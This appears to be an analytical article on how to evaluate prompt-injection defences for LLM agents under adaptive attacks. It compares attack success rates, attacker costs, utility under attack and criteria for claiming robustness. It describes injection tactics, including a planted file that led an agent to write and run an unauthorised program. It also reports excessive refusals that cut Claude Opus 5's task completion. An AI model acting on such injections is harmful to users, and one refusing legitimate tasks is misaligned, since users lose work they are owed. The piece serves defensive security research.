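On the single prompts of SEP, Llama-3.1-8B's average ASR under three adaptive attacks was 89.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 10.5% with SecPO. An average understates the risk, because a real attacker can try all three. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attacks succeeded in 13.3%, 12.5% and 1.8% of cases. If all three were run on the same cases, at least one succeeded in between 13.3% and 27.6% of them, depending on how much their successes overlap.

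Chen and colleagues also report that the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 against SecPO. These averages leave out failures, which an attacker also has to pay for. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and each failed case used all 800 attempts, the total comes to about $18 per success against Meta-SecAlign and $1,300 against SecPO. How strongly the higher cost deters attackers depends on the model they choose. Chen and colleagues' cheaper version of the search costs less than $200 for all 80 cases even if every attack fails. If it found the same seven weak cases, each success would cost under $29.

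GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights, succeeded 5.8% of the time against Llama trained with SecPO. This is weak evidence that SecPO is robust, because Pandya and colleagues' two-stage attack did better than GCG against every SecAlign model they tried, and Chen and colleagues do not report testing SecPO against it.

The successful attacks also suggest what a stronger attacker might try. Chen and colleagues examined all seven from AgentDojo and the 140 from DTaP-Bench. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and an attacker had planted a file claiming that the tests required an extra program. The agent repaired the environment but also wrote and ran the program. On the 481 DTaP cases where the injection was on a similar subject to the user's task, the ASR was 12.3%, about twice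 the rate on the rest.

SecPO's developers ran all these tests themselves. An author of *The Attacker Moves Second* confirmed that the developers had reproduced the search correctly, which is a useful check on the attack but not an independent test of the model. The SecPO paper dates from October 2026, so outsiders have had little time to attack the model, though the weights, training data and code they need are public.

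### Commercial models under similar attacks

Chen and colleagues ran the same search against two commercial models. It succeeded in 11.3% of the 80 cases against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They describe SecPO as matching GPT-5.5, which is fair, since its result differs from GPT-5.5's by two cases.

They also cite results for other models from *Render Before Reading* (2026), including attack success rates of 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 97.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That study used banking tasks, which the 80 cases leave out, and combined reinforcement learning, automated attacks and human attackers. It counted a case as broken if any of them succeeded. The budgets and tasks differ too much to rank Claude Opus 4.7 against GPT-5.5 or SecPO on these numbers.

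Chen and colleagues note that recent posts from AI companies report substantial progress on prompt injection, but they don't consider the problem solved. One reason is that some secure models complete fewer of the user's tasks. On DTaP-Bench's fixed injections, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 7.6% for SecPO and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 5 completed only 58.2% of the user's tasks under attack, while the undefended Qwen3.6-27B completed 65.8% and SecPO 74.5%. Some of these differences may not come from the models, because DTaP-Bench did not use the same agent software for all of them. On AgentDyn with no attack, Chen and colleagues found that excessive refusals contributed substantially to Claude Opus 5's lower score.

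### When an attack fails

An adaptive attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attacker is weak, and the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between the two. Yin and colleagues ran into the second problem while building PISmith, when they first trained the attacker with a standard reinforcement learning method. Meta-SecAlign blocked almost every attempt, so the attacker had few successes to learn from. It settled on a narrow set of injections and stopped exploring, with a success rate of 5% per attempt.

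Yin and colleagues changed the attacker's training to keep its output varied and to give rare successes more weight. With the same starting model, data and access, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose to 87%. A tester who had stopped before this change would have concluded that Meta-SecAlign was quite secure. An attacker is more likely to fail to learn against a stronger defence, so a run with almost no successes is weak evidence of security until someone has shown that the attacker can learn under those conditions.

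The attacking model may also refuse to help construct injections, as Chen and colleagues found with recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A tester who used one of these models without checking its output would be testing the defended model on empty or harmless text.

The best safeguard is to run the same attack on models that should be vulnerable. Chen and colleagues' genetic search broke 81.3% of the 80 AgentDojo cases on the undefended model and 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign, so its failures against SecPO are some evidence of robustness. Their PISmith result is harder to interpret. PISmith broke only 1.8% of SEP cases against SecPO on Qwen3.6-27B, but it clearly missed some weaknesses, because the genetic search broke 13.3% on the same benchmark.

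The number of cases matters too. If the attack fails in all 40 of 40 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR) still extends to about 9%.

### What the user still gets

Even when a well-run attack fails, the agent may not have done its job. In the password example, 800 emails from the stranger may all fail to get the inbox forwarded because the agent stops working when it reaches each one.

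Most of the adaptive tests can't rule this out. Chen and colleagues report U_atk for DTaP-Bench's fixed injections, but for the AgentDojo search they report adaptive ASR alongside benign utility. The search found no successful attack on SecPO's agent in 73 cases, but the published figures don't show in how many of them the agent also completed the user's task. Yin and colleagues measure usefulness only when there is no attack.

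The exception is He and colleagues' tests of RETA, which report U_atk under adaptive attack for every defence compared, including Meta-SecAlign. The figures below are averages over six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. U_atk includes runs that also served the attacker, so the last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of runs that completed only the user's task.

| | ASR | U_atk | User's task only |
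|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Undefended | 32.1% | 57.5% | 25.4–57.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 56.7–69.2% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 52.9–55.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Undefended | 14.2% | 47.1% | 32.9–47.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 42.9–47.9% |
| RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4–49.2% |

On Qwen3-4B, RETA was more secure, but Meta-SecAlign restored more capability, raising U_atk by 11.7 points while RETA lowered it by 1.7. Meta-SecAlign also completed the user's task without obeying the attacker at least as often as RETA did, even though it obeyed the attacker four times as often overall. In some of the RETA failures that He and colleagues inspected, the agent rejected the injection and then also rejected tool-output data it needed for the user's task. A user mainly worried about theft would still choose RETA.

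Meta-SecAlign's ASR is far lower here than in the other adaptive tests, partly because this figure is an average over six attacks of varying strength. The cases and the models also differ.

Even these U_atk figures may make the defences look better than they are. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer, one of the six attackers, is rewarded only when the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's, so it searches for injections that leave the user's task intact. An attacker who wanted to disrupt that task would search for text that makes the agent stop, and a defence that stops the agent whenever it detects a possible injection would be easy to exploit. None of the six attacks tests for this, because each counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

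A search also produces many runs of the same case, and U_atk can be calculated from the injection that finally worked, the last one tried, or an average over all of them. These values could differ a lot, so a study has to report which it used.

### What would justify a claim of robustness

No test can show that a model resists every possible injection, but a developer could reasonably claim robustness to a stated kind of attacker up to a stated budget. That claim would require an attack that breaks the undefended model and an earlier defence on the same cases. The developer would publish the ASR after each number of attempts, to show whether it had levelled off or was still rising when the budget ran out. A case would count as broken if any of several different attackers, including people, succeeded. If the weights were public, at least one attacker would use them.

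People outside the development team would run some of these attacks, because GCG worked much better against SecAlign when outsiders ran it. They would also record for each run whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's, both or neither. SecPO meets the first condition and part of the third. It uses three kinds of automated attack but no human attackers, and it gives no combined count. RAISED's static results meet none of the conditions.
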